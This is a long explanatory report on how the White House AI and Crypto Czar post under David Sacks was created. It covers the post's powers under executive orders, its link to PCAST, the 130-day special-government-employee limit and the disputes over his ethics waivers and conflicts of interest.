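# The White House AI and Crypto Czar under David Sacks: how the post was created and structured

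## The December 2024 announcement and the post it created

The White House AI and Crypto Czar was a new policy post in President Donald Trump's second administration. Trump announced it on 5 December 2024, about six weeks before his inauguration, and chose the venture capitalist David Sacks to fill it. Sacks held the post part-time from January 2025 until March 2026. It was publicly known as "AI and Crypto Czar", but its formal title, used in executive orders and ethics memoranda, was Special Advisor for AI and Crypto.

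Sacks, then 52, had been chief operating officer of the payments company PayPal and had founded Yammer, a workplace messaging firm that Microsoft bought for $1.2 billion in 2012. He founded the investment firm Craft Ventures in 2017 and co-hosted *All-In*, a popular technology podcast. In June 2024 he co-hosted a fundraiser for Trump at his San Francisco home, where tickets cost $300,000 each, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Names David Sacks as White House AI and Crypto Czar* (2024).

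### The statement of 5 December 2024

*Statement by President-elect Donald J. Trump* (Trump, 2024) described the whole job in five sentences. It first gave the broadest duty, saying Sacks would "guide policy for the Administration in Artificial Intelligence and Cryptocurrency". The word "guide" leaves open whether he would decide anything himself. Part of the AI agenda was already public, since Trump had promised to repeal President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers to safety-test new models.

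Trump then gave Sacks the goal of making America "the clear global leader in both areas", but set no deadline or measure of success. Sacks would also "safeguard Free Speech online" and steer the country away from "Big Tech bias and censorship", duties that extended beyond AI and crypto to online platforms in general. Trump named no law, agency or programme for carrying out either duty. Both issues were long-standing interests of Sacks, who had also opposed censorship in AI models, as TIME reported.

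The crypto duty was more concrete, as Sacks would work on a legal framework to give the industry "the clarity it has been asking for". The main dispute was whether a digital asset counts as a security, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates, or as a commodity, which falls under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). The House of Representatives had passed a bill in May 2024 that would have put certain digital assets under the CFTC, but the Senate had not passed it. Sacks praised the bill on his podcast that November. A White House adviser could press for such a law and help draft it, but only Congress could enact it, and the two commissions would still write the detailed rules. Bloomberg Government expected the czar to act as a liaison between Trump, Congress and the agencies.

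Last, Trump wrote that Sacks would lead the "Presidential Council of Advisors for Science and Technology", meaning the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). This was the only duty in the statement that involved an existing institution.

The rest of the text was a short biography of Sacks and a line of congratulation. Trump did not mention staff, a budget, a superior, legal authority or working hours. Within a day, Bloomberg Government learned that the post would be part-time and that Sacks would stay at Craft. He had already explained on *All-In* that a "key man" clause in his firm's legal documents, a provision that ties a fund to a named person, would probably rule out a full-time government job. The other details remained unknown. Axios' *Trump names Musk ally David Sacks "AI & crypto czar"* (2024) pointed out that the role did not officially exist, so it was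 unclear how it would fit into the government.

### What a White House "czar" is

Journalists, and sometimes presidents, use "czar" for an official who coordinates one area of policy across many departments. The term has no legal meaning in American government. *The Debate Over Selected Presidential Assistants and Advisors* (2014), a Congressional Research Service report, traces it back at least to Franklin Roosevelt. A newspaper cartoon of September 1942 showed his czars of prices, production and ships squeezed onto one throne, wondering where the new economic czar would sit. Richard Nixon appointed John Love as energy czar in 1973. In 1998 Bill Clinton put John Koskinen, the "Y2K czar", in charge of preparing for the year 2000 computer problem.

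Roosevelt's executive order gave his assistants "no authority over anyone in any department or agency". Later czars have also had little formal power, because of the Constitution's Appointments Clause. The Supreme Court reads the clause to mean that anyone who exercises "significant authority pursuant to the laws of the United States" is an officer. Congress must create the office, and the Senate must confirm the most senior officers. An adviser who only coordinates and recommends exercises no such authority, so the president can appoint him alone and at once, but he cannot make binding rules or spend public money on his own decision.

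The drug czar is the best-known exception. Congress created that post, the Director of National Drug Control Policy, by statute. The director needs Senate confirmation, ranks with the heads of departments, hires staff, reviews agencies' drug budgets and can move funds between them. The Congressional Research Service contrasted this post with Barack Obama's Director of Urban Affairs, which was based on an executive order. It concluded that the urban affairs director's access to the president could give him great political influence over agencies, but not necessarily legal authority. The post Trump's statement described for Sacks was much closer to the urban affairs director's than to the drug czar's.

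A czar can have considerable influence without authority. Biden's competition czar, Tim Wu, helped run regular meetings of cabinet members and agency leaders on competition policy, and *Trump Taps David Sacks as AI and Crypto Czar* (Sokler, Hecht and colleagues, 2024) suggested this as a possible model for Sacks. Scholars disagree on how often czars succeed. One quoted by the Congressional Research Service thought that they sometimes achieve "real success", while another held that they generally fail and blur the lines of authority between the White House and the departments. Congress has some leverage over posts it never approved because it controls their funding. In spending laws for 2012 and 2014, it barred the use of federal money for the salaries of several of Obama's czars.

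### The part-time status and the neighbouring offices

Sacks entered government as a special government employee (SGE). The law defines an SGE as someone who performs temporary duties, paid or unpaid, for no more than 130 days in any 365-day period (reproduced in the Federal Labor Relations Authority's *Selected Conflict of Interest Statutes*). Congress created the category in 1962 because it had concluded that the government could not get the experts it needed if they had to give up their private careers for a temporary job, according to the federal ethics guidance *Special Government Employees*.

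SGEs face looser ethics rules than regular employees, but early coverage sometimes exaggerated the difference. Axios' *Trump picks David Sacks as his AI guy* (2024) reported that Sacks would face no financial disclosure requirements. In fact, executive-branch SGEs who do not have to file a public report must file a confidential one, as the Congressional Research Service explained. Bloomberg Government reported more accurately that Sacks would not have to sell his assets or disclose them publicly, but would have to stay out of matters that could affect his holdings.

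Three other bodies already had a claim on the same subjects.

The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) is a White House office created by Congress. The Senate confirms its director, who can also hold the title of Assistant to the President for Science and Technology, the president's science adviser. OSTP develops and coordinates science and technology policy across the government, including AI policy, so its work overlapped with the czar's from the start.

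PCAST advises the president and has no power to run programmes or regulate. Its members come mostly from universities and companies. Global Government Forum's *Trump combines AI and crypto in White House ‘czar’ role* (2024) described it as the only body of advisers from outside the federal government assigned to recommend science, technology and innovation policy to the president. Leading it would give Sacks a platform and access to prominent advisers, but no control over an agency.

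The Commerce Department, by contrast, has legal powers and a large staff. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces export controls, including the rules on which countries can buy advanced American AI chips. The department also houses the government's unit for testing AI models, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A czar who wanted to change chip exports or model testing would have to work through the Commerce Secretary or the president.

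### First reactions

Both industries mostly welcomed the appointment. Fox Business' *Crypto industry celebrates Trump appointing David Sacks as AI, crypto 'czar'* reported that Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of Circle, which issues a digital currency pegged to the dollar, saw it as an acknowledgement that crypto and AI were the most strategic new technologies for the country. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, posted his congratulations the same day, according to CUNY's journalism school (2024). Tony Samp, head of AI policy at the law firm DLA Piper, told TIME that a designated AI leader could help the government act as a whole and work closely with private industry. Representative French Hill, a Republican who was then a candidate to chair the House Financial Services Committee, said he looked forward to working with Sacks.

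Some of those who welcomed the appointment wanted more regulation than Sacks did. The Center for AI Policy, a group that urged Congress to require safe AI, called him "experienced and thoughtful" and hoped for policies that would protect both innovation and national security. Many of these supporters expected to deal with the new office, and their praise is better evidence of what they hoped for than of what the post could do. Others in Silicon Valley were critical. The investor Paul Graham objected to Sacks's character, writing on X that he knew him to be "an awful person".

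The main doubt about the job was how much power it carried. "As a chief White House adviser, Sacks has no legal authority," Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI, Crypto Czar Faces 'Tough Job' to Promote Industries* (2024) noted five days after the announcement. Ritchie Torres, a Democratic congressman who liked Sacks's enthusiasm for technology, said the positions that mattered most for crypto were at the SEC and the CFTC, and he could not see what effect a czar would have. Axios wrote that Sacks sounded "more like an adviser" than a czar and wondered how much authority he could build "with only one foot in government". Nik Marda, who worked on AI governance at Mozilla, told TIME that czar roles depend more on relationships than on formal powers. On that view, Sacks's standing with Trump, which was high, mattered more than his lack of legal authority.

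The second worry was conflicts of interest. Sacks had invested in the cryptocurrency Solana and had launched an AI-based work chat app, Glue. Craft held stakes in the crypto companies BitGo and Bitwise. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had advised Biden's White House on AI, told TIME that the duties in the announcement closely resembled those of the OSTP director and "the only difference is lack of oversight". NYU Stern's *Trump’s Selection of an “AI Czar” Raises Concerns About Conflicts of Interest* (2024) raised the question of how far the business interests of Sacks and his ally Elon Musk would shape policy.

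The ethics rules did not settle this worry. Sacks's post covered all of AI and crypto, and he had investments across both, so stepping aside from every matter that affected them would have left him little to do. He could sell the holdings, or the White House could grant him an ethics waiver, a written finding that lets an official work on matters affecting his own finances. He later sold some of the holdings and received a waiver.

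A dispute over the size of the job broke out before Sacks had started. On 20 December 2024, Fortune's *Trump AI and crypto ‘czar’ role is being scaled back* (2024) reported that the intended role had shifted from leadership to something closer to general advice. According to Singh (2024) in *Just-In*, Fortune relied on two people familiar with the transition team, who attributed the change to Sacks's decision not to divest from Craft. Sacks called the report "total nonsense" and said the role was what he had asked for, with half his time spent in Washington directing policy and half in Silicon Valley keeping up with the technology.

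Neither account is easy to confirm, because Fortune's sources were anonymous and Sacks had an interest in denying a demotion. But the part-time arrangement was not a late reduction of his role, because Bloomberg Government had reported it on 6 December, and half of a normal working year is about 130 days, the SGE limit. Trump's statement also had not defined any powers that the transition team could then have taken away.

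### Timeline, December 2024 to October 2026

- 5 December 2024: Trump announced the post and named Sacks to it.
- 22 December 2024: Trump chose Michael Kratsios, a technology official from his first term, to direct OSTP.
- 20 January 2025: Trump took office, and Sacks's time as Special Advisor began.
- 23 January 2025: Trump signed executive orders on AI and crypto with Sacks at his side, a scene that the NZ Herald later described.
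- March 2025: Sacks and Craft had divested more than $200 million in crypto holdings, as Weiss (2025), in *U.S. crypto czar’s $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood*, reported from an ethics memo.
- July 2025: The White House published its AI Action Plan.
- December 2025: Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. In the same month, after a *New York Times* investigation of Sacks's holdings, Michigan Public (2025) carried the law professor Kathleen Clark's description of his waivers as "sham ethics waivers".
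- 25 March 2026: Trump appointed PCAST's first members, whom he introduced in the White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026). Sacks became a co-chair, a choice that the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group, criticised.
- 26 March 2026: Sacks left the czar post. DL News' *President Trump’s crypto czar is stepping down* linked his exit to the 130-day limit.
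- 4 October 2026: News broke that Trump had picked Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new federal AI task force, in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) among other outlets. Duster (2026), in *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, gave the task force's name as the "Super Intelligence Force".

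## What the executive orders gave the post, and its link to PCAST

Trump gave the post its formal tasks through executive orders, which are a president's written instructions to the executive branch. He signed three on 23 January 2025, his fourth day in office, covering crypto, AI and PCAST. He signed a fourth, on state AI laws, on 11 December 2025. All four assign tasks to the "Special Advisor for AI and Crypto" and none mentions Sacks, so the tasks belonged to whoever held the title.

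### The crypto order: chair of a working group

The post's strongest role came from Executive Order 14178, published in the Federal Register as *Strengthening American Leadership in Digital Financial Technology* (2025). In it, Trump created the President's Working Group on Digital Asset Markets and made the Special Advisor, who worked part-time, its chair. The other 11 members, who could send someone in their place, included the Treasury and Commerce Secretaries, the Attorney General, the heads of the SEC and the CFTC, and the president's science adviser.

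The order gave agencies 30 days to list every regulation and guidance document that affected digital assets, and 60 days to send the chair their recommendations on which to rescind or change. The group had 180 days, until 22 July 2025, to send Trump a report proposing a federal regulatory framework and evaluating a national stockpile of digital assets. The White House released the report on 30 July, according to CryptoSlate's *Executive Order 14178*.

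The chair could invite other officials to meetings and choose an executive director to run the group day to day. But the group was part of the National Economic Council, the White House body that coordinates economic policy, and its report went to Trump through his economic adviser. The order also had no rule for settling disagreements, so Sacks could not overrule a member.

In March 2025, about four months before the group's report was due, Trump signed an order establishing a Strategic Bitcoin Reserve and a Digital Asset Stockpile, as Fox Business' *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council* recounted. Congress passed the first major piece of the promised legal framework, the GENIUS Act, in July 2025. It regulates payment stablecoins, which are digital currencies designed to hold a steady value.

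### The AI order: joint author of a plan

Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025) gave the Assistant to the President for Science and Technology (APST), the Special Advisor and the national security adviser 180 days to "develop and submit" an AI action plan. They had to coordinate with Trump's economic and domestic policy advisers, his budget director and the heads of other relevant agencies. Only the APST and the national security adviser could decide which agencies were relevant. The White House published the plan on 23 July 2025, according to Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025), one day after the deadline for submitting it to Trump.

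The same three officials also had to "immediately" review everything agencies had done under Biden's 2023 AI order, which Trump had revoked, and to identify actions that stood in the way of the new policy of American "global AI dominance". Agency heads would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose doing so, as far as the law allowed.

The AI order gave the Special Advisor no role in two follow-up tasks. The APST and the agency heads were to arrange exemptions from the old rules until those rules could be changed. The budget director, in coordination with the APST, had 60 days to revise two memoranda on the government's use and purchase of AI. The order therefore gave Michael Kratsios, who became APST, a larger formal role than Sacks.

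### The December 2025 order: mostly a consultant

With Executive Order 14365, Trump tried to stop states from enforcing AI laws he considered too burdensome. The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), mentions the Special Advisor often, but mainly as someone other officials must consult.

The Attorney General had 30 days to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The task force would consult the Special Advisor and three other White House officials "from time to time" about which laws to challenge. The Commerce Secretary had 90 days to publish an evaluation of state AI laws, after consulting the same four officials.

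For three other tasks, the Special Advisor was the only White House official whom agencies had to consult:

- All agencies had to assess whether they could attach conditions about state AI laws to their discretionary grants. The order set no deadline for this.
- The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission had 90 days to issue a policy statement on when federal consumer protection law overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs.
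- The chairman of the Federal Communications Commission had to begin considering a national disclosure standard for AI models within 90 days of the Commerce Department's list of objectionable state laws.

Consultation gave Sacks a chance to influence these decisions early, but he could not veto them. The order gave him no role in one of its strongest threats, which was to make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband programme. The Commerce Department alone would write the notice that did this.

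Sacks's one drafting task was to "jointly prepare" a legislative recommendation with the APST. It was to propose a uniform federal framework for AI that would override conflicting state laws, but could not propose overriding state laws in areas such as child safety and a state's own use of AI. The order set no deadline. Fox Business reported that by late March 2026 the White House had unveiled a national AI policy framework that aimed at a "consistent" standard.

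### How the announced duties compare with the orders

| Duty announced in December 2024 | Task in the four orders | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Guide AI policy | Develop the action plan; prepare a legislative recommendation; be consulted on state AI laws | Shared |
| Guide crypto policy and work on a legal framework | Chair the digital-assets working group | Formal task; report sent through the economic adviser |
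| Lead PCAST | Co-chair PCAST | Shared with the APST |
| Safeguard free speech online and steer away from "Big Tech bias and censorship" | None | No order behind it |

The AI orders contain some language similar to the free speech duty. Trump wrote in January 2025 that AI systems must be "free from ideological bias", and in December that a national framework should prevent censorship. But he was writing about AI, and he did not give the Special Advisor any duties concerning online platforms in either order.

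### The clause that protects agencies' authority

All four orders end with the same general provisions. The most important for an adviser is that nothing in the order shall "impair or otherwise affect" the authority granted by law to a department or agency, or to its head.

If the working group recommended that the SEC drop a regulation, the SEC would still have to use its own legal procedures to drop it. The Commerce Secretary had to consult Sacks about state AI laws, but could then publish an evaluation that Sacks disliked. Under the orders, agencies directly owed him only information and recommendations.

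The clause also protects the budget director's role in budgetary, administrative and legislative proposals, so the bill that Sacks and Kratsios were to recommend did not bypass the budget office. Other provisions make the orders subject to available funding and prevent anyone from suing the government based on them. None of the four orders gave the Special Advisor his own budget.

Trump used the same clause in a September 2025 order that merely extended a list of advisory committees, so it was not a restriction aimed at Sacks. It also did not limit how much Sacks's standing with Trump might lead an agency head to defer to him.

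### From leading PCAST to co-chairing it

When Trump announced that Sacks would lead PCAST, he had not yet chosen a director for OSTP. McKenzie (2024) pointed out in *Tech VC to be Trump's PCAST Chair, AI and Crypto 'Czar'* that the OSTP director typically chairs or co-chairs the council. Seven weeks later, Executive Order 14177 made the APST and the Special Advisor co-chairs, which gave Sacks less than the announcement had promised but followed custom.

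The order, published in the Federal Register as *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2025), limits the council to 24 members, including both co-chairs. An APST who also directs OSTP may add the government's chief technology officer, but the Special Advisor may not. The president appoints everyone else from outside the federal government.

Besides advising the president, PCAST must "meet regularly", gather ideas from researchers, companies, states and others, and answer requests from the president or the co-chairs. It also serves as the advisory panel that two older laws require, one on high-performance computing and the other on nanotechnology.

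The co-chairs can ask agencies for scientific and technological information, which agency heads must provide as far as the law permits. They can also request security clearances for members and name up to two vice chairs. The Department of Energy supplies funding and staff support. Members work without pay but can claim travel expenses.

Trump gave the council two years, so it would have expired on 23 January 2027. In September 2025, he signed Executive Order 14354 (Federal Register, 2025), which extended it to 30 September 2027. He had not yet appointed any outside members when he signed the extension.

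Trump established PCAST by executive order on 23 January 2025, but some press reports give the wrong date. Fox Business wrote that he had established it on 25 March 2026. It also presented the co-chair's seat as an expansion of Sacks's role, though the seat had come with his post since January 2025. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, dated the order three days early, to the first day of Trump's second term.

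### The first members

Trump named PCAST's first 13 members on 25 March 2026, 14 months after he founded the council. In his first term, he left PCAST dormant for nearly three years, then issued the order reconstituting it and named seven members on the same day in October 2019 (Thomas and Ambrose, 2019, *Trump Reconstitutes the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology*). The second-term council had members much earlier in the presidency, but had none for more than half of its original two-year term.

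The American Institute of Physics, an association of scientific societies, compared the new members with those of earlier councils. *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026) found that almost all the new members were current or former chief executives of major technology companies. They included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. The only university scientist was John Martinis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara.

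In Trump's first term, eight of the 15 PCAST members were university scientists. Of the seven from industry, only two were chief executives, and the other five ran research divisions or were chief technology officers. Taylor found a similar mix under Clinton, George W. Bush, Obama and Biden. Only two of the 13 had served before: Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, under Biden, and Michael Dell, under Bush.

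The comparison is by occupation, so it does not measure the executives' scientific knowledge. Two of them run nuclear energy companies whose products depend on advanced research. Trump could still change the balance, because the 13 appointees and two co-chairs left nine places open and the White House promised more appointments. Even so, the first list strongly favoured technology executives over researchers. R&D World's *How one corner of Silicon Valley captured Trump's science and tech council* noted that David Friedberg, one of the 13, co-hosts *All-In* with Sacks.

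### Who holds the second co-chair's seat?

The basis for Sacks's own place on the council is unclear. The order gives a seat to the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto. On 25 March the White House named Sacks co-chair without using that title, and the next day he said he had given up the czar post. Read literally, the order then gave him no seat, and he was not one of the 13 outside members either.

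Contemporary accounts conflict on his status. An unnamed senior Trump adviser told Fox Business that Sacks would remain czar. On 9 April, Zeitzer (2026) still called him Special Advisor in *White House Announces New Members of President's Council on Science and Technology*, but she was describing the terms of the 2025 order and may have taken the title from it. R&D World called him the "outgoing" czar. The American Educational Research Association wrote in *President Trump Announces Appointments to Science and Technology Advisory Council* that he had "most recently served" in that post.

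An amending order could have fixed the mismatch. Biden amended his own PCAST order in September 2021 to allow up to 32 members, according to the archived White House's *Documents & Reports*. Trump does not appear to have amended his. The notes on his order in the Federal Register (2025), in a copy from August 2026, list the September 2025 extension but no amendment. In late October 2026, the White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026) still cited the original order as the council's basis. No separate appointment for Sacks has been found.

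Sacks may have kept the formal title after he stopped working as czar, in which case his seat would still match the order. More likely, Trump chose him as co-chair without amending the order, since the White House dropped the title from its announcement and Sacks said he had given it up. The mismatch probably has little practical effect, because Trump can amend the order at any time and outsiders cannot sue to enforce it. It could matter if Trump appoints a new Special Advisor, who would have a claim under the order to Sacks's seat.

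### What PCAST has done

There is little sign that PCAST did any work before March 2026. Representative Valerie Foushee, a Democrat who asked the administration for more transparency about PCAST, noted that the administration's 2025 science and technology highlights did not mention the council.

The public record since then is also limited. Federal law requires notice of PCAST meetings in the Federal Register, as the Department of Energy's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST)* (2024) noted in announcing a meeting of Biden's council. No similar notice has been found for the new council, although its members may have met informally.

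PCAST's first publicly known assignment came on 15 October 2026 from the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that Clayton chairs. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) says the task force agreed at its first official meeting to commission a PCAST report on AI risk. The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications (those with both civilian and military or harmful uses), and "model control and accountability". PCAST's founding order does not list a task force among those who can request its advice, so the formal request would presumably have to come from Trump or the co-chairs.

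Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the meeting also started a 120-day period for the task force to work out how the government should handle AI. That period ends in mid-February 2027, about three weeks after PCAST would have expired without the September 2025 extension.

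## What personnel and ethics records show about the part-time status

As an SGE, Sacks could advise the president and remain a partner at Craft. The status limited how many days he could work for the government, but the main federal conflict-of-interest law still applied to him. Much more is public about his investments than about how many days he worked.

### How the 130-day limit works

The limit comes from section 202 of title 18 of the U.S. Code and covers "any period" of 365 consecutive days. Read literally, this is a moving window. An official who worked 100 days between July and December could work only 30 more before the following July, when the earliest days would start to drop out of the count. Guidance from the Office of Government Ethics (OGE), which oversees executive branch ethics rules, is simpler. Agencies look at one 365-day period at a time, starting from the date of appointment.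 Sacks's first period therefore ran from about 20 January 2025 to 19 January 2026.

Part of a day counts as one of a special government employee's 130 days. The Justice Department reaffirmed this long-standing interpretation in a legal opinion, which the Office of Government Ethics summarised for agencies. The office counts any day on which the employee receives government pay or does more than trivial work. A two-hour policy call from San Francisco would use up one of the 130 days, but a one-line email might not.

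The 130-day limit is closer to an estimate than a hard cap. The Office of Government Ethics ties special government employee (SGE) status to "days of expected service", so the agency must estimate in good faith how much someone will work when it appoints them. Someone who unexpectedly passes 130 days remains an SGE until the 365-day period ends, and the agency must then decide whether they still qualify. But if an agency expects from the start that someone will work full-time, it cannot properly appoint them as an SGE, and the stricter rules for regular employees apply.

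Over a full year, 130 days comes to two and a half days a week, and at full-time hours it lasts 26 weeks. The date on which he reached the limit depends on how fast he used his days:

| Pace from 20 January 2025 | 130th day of work |
|---|---|
| Every calendar day | 29 May 2025 |
| Every business day | 25 July 2025 |
| Two and a half days a week | Mid-January 2026 |
| Just over two days a week | Late March 2026 |

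The July date accounts for five federal holidays. Sacks held the title for about 430 calendar days, so he could have stayed within 130 working days only if he worked part-time throughout or took long breaks.

### The conflict rules that still applied

Section 208 of the same title makes it a crime for an executive-branch official, including an SGE, to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter that would have a "direct and predictable effect" on his own finances. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, set out the rule in a letter to Sacks on 6 March 2025 (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). The law covers recommendations and advice as well as decisions, so Sacks's lack of formal power did not exempt him.

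Other rules are looser for SGEs. A private employer can pay an SGE for time he spends on government work, which section 209 forbids for regular employees. Craft could therefore keep paying Sacks, who took no government salary. SGEs also face narrower limits on representing private parties before the government.

Sacks's financial disclosure form was confidential. Special government employees usually have to file a public report if they work more than 60 days and earn more than the top grade of the ordinary federal pay scale, so Senator Elizabeth Warren asked whether Sacks would do both. He was unpaid and so did not meet the pay condition. Most of what outsiders know about his holdings comes from his two ethics waivers, which the White House published.

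### The September 2025 letter about his working days

On 17 September 2025, when Sacks had been in the post for nearly eight months, eight members of Congress led by Warren and Representative Melanie Stansbury wrote to ask him whether he had passed the limit. In the letter, released by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025), they calculated the May and July dates in the table and noted that the day of writing was the administration's 167th business day.

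They also cited press reports in which Craft said that Sacks was splitting his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit, and the White House said that he counted only the days he worked as czar. A White House colleague had reportedly said that Sacks had "no intention of leaving".

The lawmakers asked for his personnel form, a list of every day he had worked and the name of whoever was tracking those days. They also asked how many days he had spent in Washington, and whether he had taken meetings or answered official emails from elsewhere. They set a deadline of 1 October. Neither the *New York Times* investigation published two months later nor Reuters' report on his departure mentions a reply.

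The letter showed that a full-time czar would have used up the allowed days by July, but it contained no evidence that Sacks had worked full-time. The question about remote work was the most important because, if Sacks dealt with government business on his Silicon Valley days, most of those days also counted toward the limit, and a schedule that looked half-time could have exceeded it. Without the list of days, outsiders could not check the White House's account.

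### The crypto waiver

Section 208 lets the official who appointed someone waive the conflict rule if the person's financial interest is "not so substantial as to be deemed likely to affect the integrity" of their work. White House counsel David Warrington signed Sacks's crypto waiver on 5 March 2025. The waiver covered any conflict over "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry", according to The Lever, an investigative news site.

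In ethics law, a matter of general applicability affects a whole industry or other identifiable group, such as a regulation for all stablecoin issuers. Warrington's wording did not cover a contract, lawsuit or investigation involving a named company, which is a different type of matter. The Lever's description of the waiver as "blanket" is fair for industry-wide crypto policy, which was most of Sacks's job, but the waiver did not clear him to work on a case against a company he partly owned.

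Sacks and Craft had sold more than $200 million in crypto assets, at least $85 million of which belonged to Sacks personally. Their earlier holdings included Bitcoin, Ethereum and Solana, and Sacks had owned shares in the crypto exchange Coinbase and the brokerage Robinhood. He kept stakes in BitGo, which stores digital assets for clients, and Lightning Labs, which develops Bitcoin software. According to Weiss's report on the memo, these stakes made up about 2.5% and 1.1% of Sacks's total assets. Weiss attributed the memo to OGE, but it came from the White House.

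On 5 May, Warren sent OGE questions about the waiver in a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2025) also published. She noted that Sacks's remaining private crypto investments made up less than 3.8% of his investment assets, and that he was still selling three other holdings when Warrington signed the waiver. The White House acknowledged that Sacks could affect the value of his own investments, but considered the stakes too small a part of his wealth to influence him.

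In *Can there be competency without conflict in Washington?* (Shontell, 2025), Fortune's editor-in-chief cited an estimated net worth of $2 billion for Sacks. If his investment assets were about that size, even 3.8% of them would be $76 million.

The timing added to the suspicion. On 2 March, three days before Warrington signed the waiver, Trump announced a crypto reserve that would hold five currencies. These were the five largest holdings of a fund run by Bitwise, a company Craft had invested in. Sacks replied that he had sold all his cryptocurrency before the administration began. On 4 March Craft updated its website to show that it had left Bitwise in January.

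Warren's 6 March letter asked for the exact dates of both sales and whether Sacks had received any waivers. She did not yet know about the waiver dated 5 March. Sacks had not replied by 5 May.

### The AI waiver

Sources give different dates for the second waiver. The New York Times' *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025) found that Sacks received both waivers in March 2025. Axios (2025) reported on an AI memo that the White House posted online on 13 June. Both accounts can be correct if the White House granted the waiver in March and published it in June. In that case, Sacks worked on AI policy for more than two months before the public could read the waiver's terms.

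According to the memo, Sacks was selling his stakes in companies that develop leading AI models or run very large data centres, including Meta, Amazon and Elon Musk's xAI. He kept many smaller investments, and the White House again concluded that they were not substantial enough to affect his work. More debatably, it found that many software companies did not use AI "in their core business in any material way", but added that many were likely to do so in the future.

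The Times found that Sacks, directly or through Craft, still had 708 technology investments. It linked 449 of them to AI and another 20 to crypto. The waiver classed only 11 of these 449 as AI interests and listed the other 438 as software or hardware companies. Yet those 438 companies advertised AI products or services, and 41 had "AI" in their names. For example, the waiver described the data analysis company Palantir as "software as a service", although Palantir's website promoted its AI-powered automation.

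The White House, by contrast, said Sacks had sold or begun to sell "over 99 percent" of the holdings that could raise a conflict of interest concern. Both this figure and the Times's can be accurate, because the White House counted only holdings it regarded as potential conflicts, while the Times counted every company with ties to AI, however small the stake. Neither measures how much money Sacks could gain. The public filings do not give the value of his remaining AI and crypto stakes or say when he sold the others.

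### The dispute over what he kept

Kathleen Clark, the law professor who called the waivers a "sham", objected to both their breadth and how they were written. She told NPR, in a report carried by Michigan Public, that they lacked rigorous and objective ethics analysis and were "like a presidential pardon in advance". Any valid waiver under section 208 protects an official from prosecution for the work it covers, so that effect alone does not make Sacks's waivers improper. Her criticism of the analysis is stronger, because the White House judged both the size of the stakes and which companies counted as AI businesses.

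NPR described such waivers as routine paperwork that SGEs often receive. But NOTUS, a political news site, counted only five people who had received them from the White House in Trump's second term, including Sacks and three cabinet secretaries.

Sacks said on his podcast that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars in promising investments and that the job had cost him money. His spokeswoman, Jessica Hoffman, said he had followed the SGE rules and that OGE had determined which types of AI investment he should sell. A White House spokeswoman said he had stayed out of matters affecting his finances until he sold the conflicting holdings or received a waiver. The Block's *White House AI and crypto czar David Sacks rejects fresh conflict* (2025) reports that his lawyers accused the Times of ignoring ethics guidance. The Times stood by its reporting.

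Sacks also said that OGE had approved his waivers. The law requires the White House to consult OGE where practicable, but not to get its approval. In the crypto waiver, the White House stressed that the decision was its own, and Warren could not tell from the document whether OGE had supported or opposed it. Trump had fired OGE's Senate-confirmed director a month before the waiver, which made the office's independence harder to judge.

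A bill from Warren and Stansbury would have required the Office of Government Ethics to agree before the White House issued a waiver to a special government employee like Sacks. It would also have made his financial disclosure public and required him to recuse himself from more matters, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren, Stansbury, Members of Congress Launch Investigation* (2025).

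BitGo is the clearest example of a possible benefit. Sacks promoted the GENIUS Act, the stablecoin law that Congress passed in July 2025, and BitGo works with companies that issue stablecoins. BitGo advertised its service as meeting the new rules, and in September it filed to sell shares to the public. Craft's 7.8% stake was worth more than $130 million at the company's 2023 valuation, though only part of that would have been Sacks's. Hoffman said the law contained no specific benefit for BitGo. Craft left the investment in 2026, according to the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026).

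The Times' other examples are weaker. Sacks had a stake in the defence company Anduril, which announced a $159 million Army contract two months after the AI Action Plan promoted military uses of AI. Anduril said it already had a relationship with the Army. Vultron, which makes AI software for government contractors, mentioned Sacks's White House role when it announced funding from Craft and other investors, but its chief executive said the company had secured the money before Sacks took office.

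The Times did not report that Sacks had intervened for a particular company in which he held a stake. But the policies he supported helped industries in which he kept investments, and the waivers allowed that kind of work.

Sacks had planned for his podcast, *All-In*, to host the July 2025 event where Trump presented the AI Action Plan. The podcast asked potential sponsors for $1 million each in return for access to a private reception and other events. Two people told the Times that White House chief of staff Susie Wiles stepped in to prevent *All-In* from being the only host. Hoffman said the reception never took place and that the podcast lost money on the event. Sacks gave up podcast revenue related to AI and crypto but could still share in income from event tickets and an *All-In* brand of tequila.

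### The case for part-time outside experts

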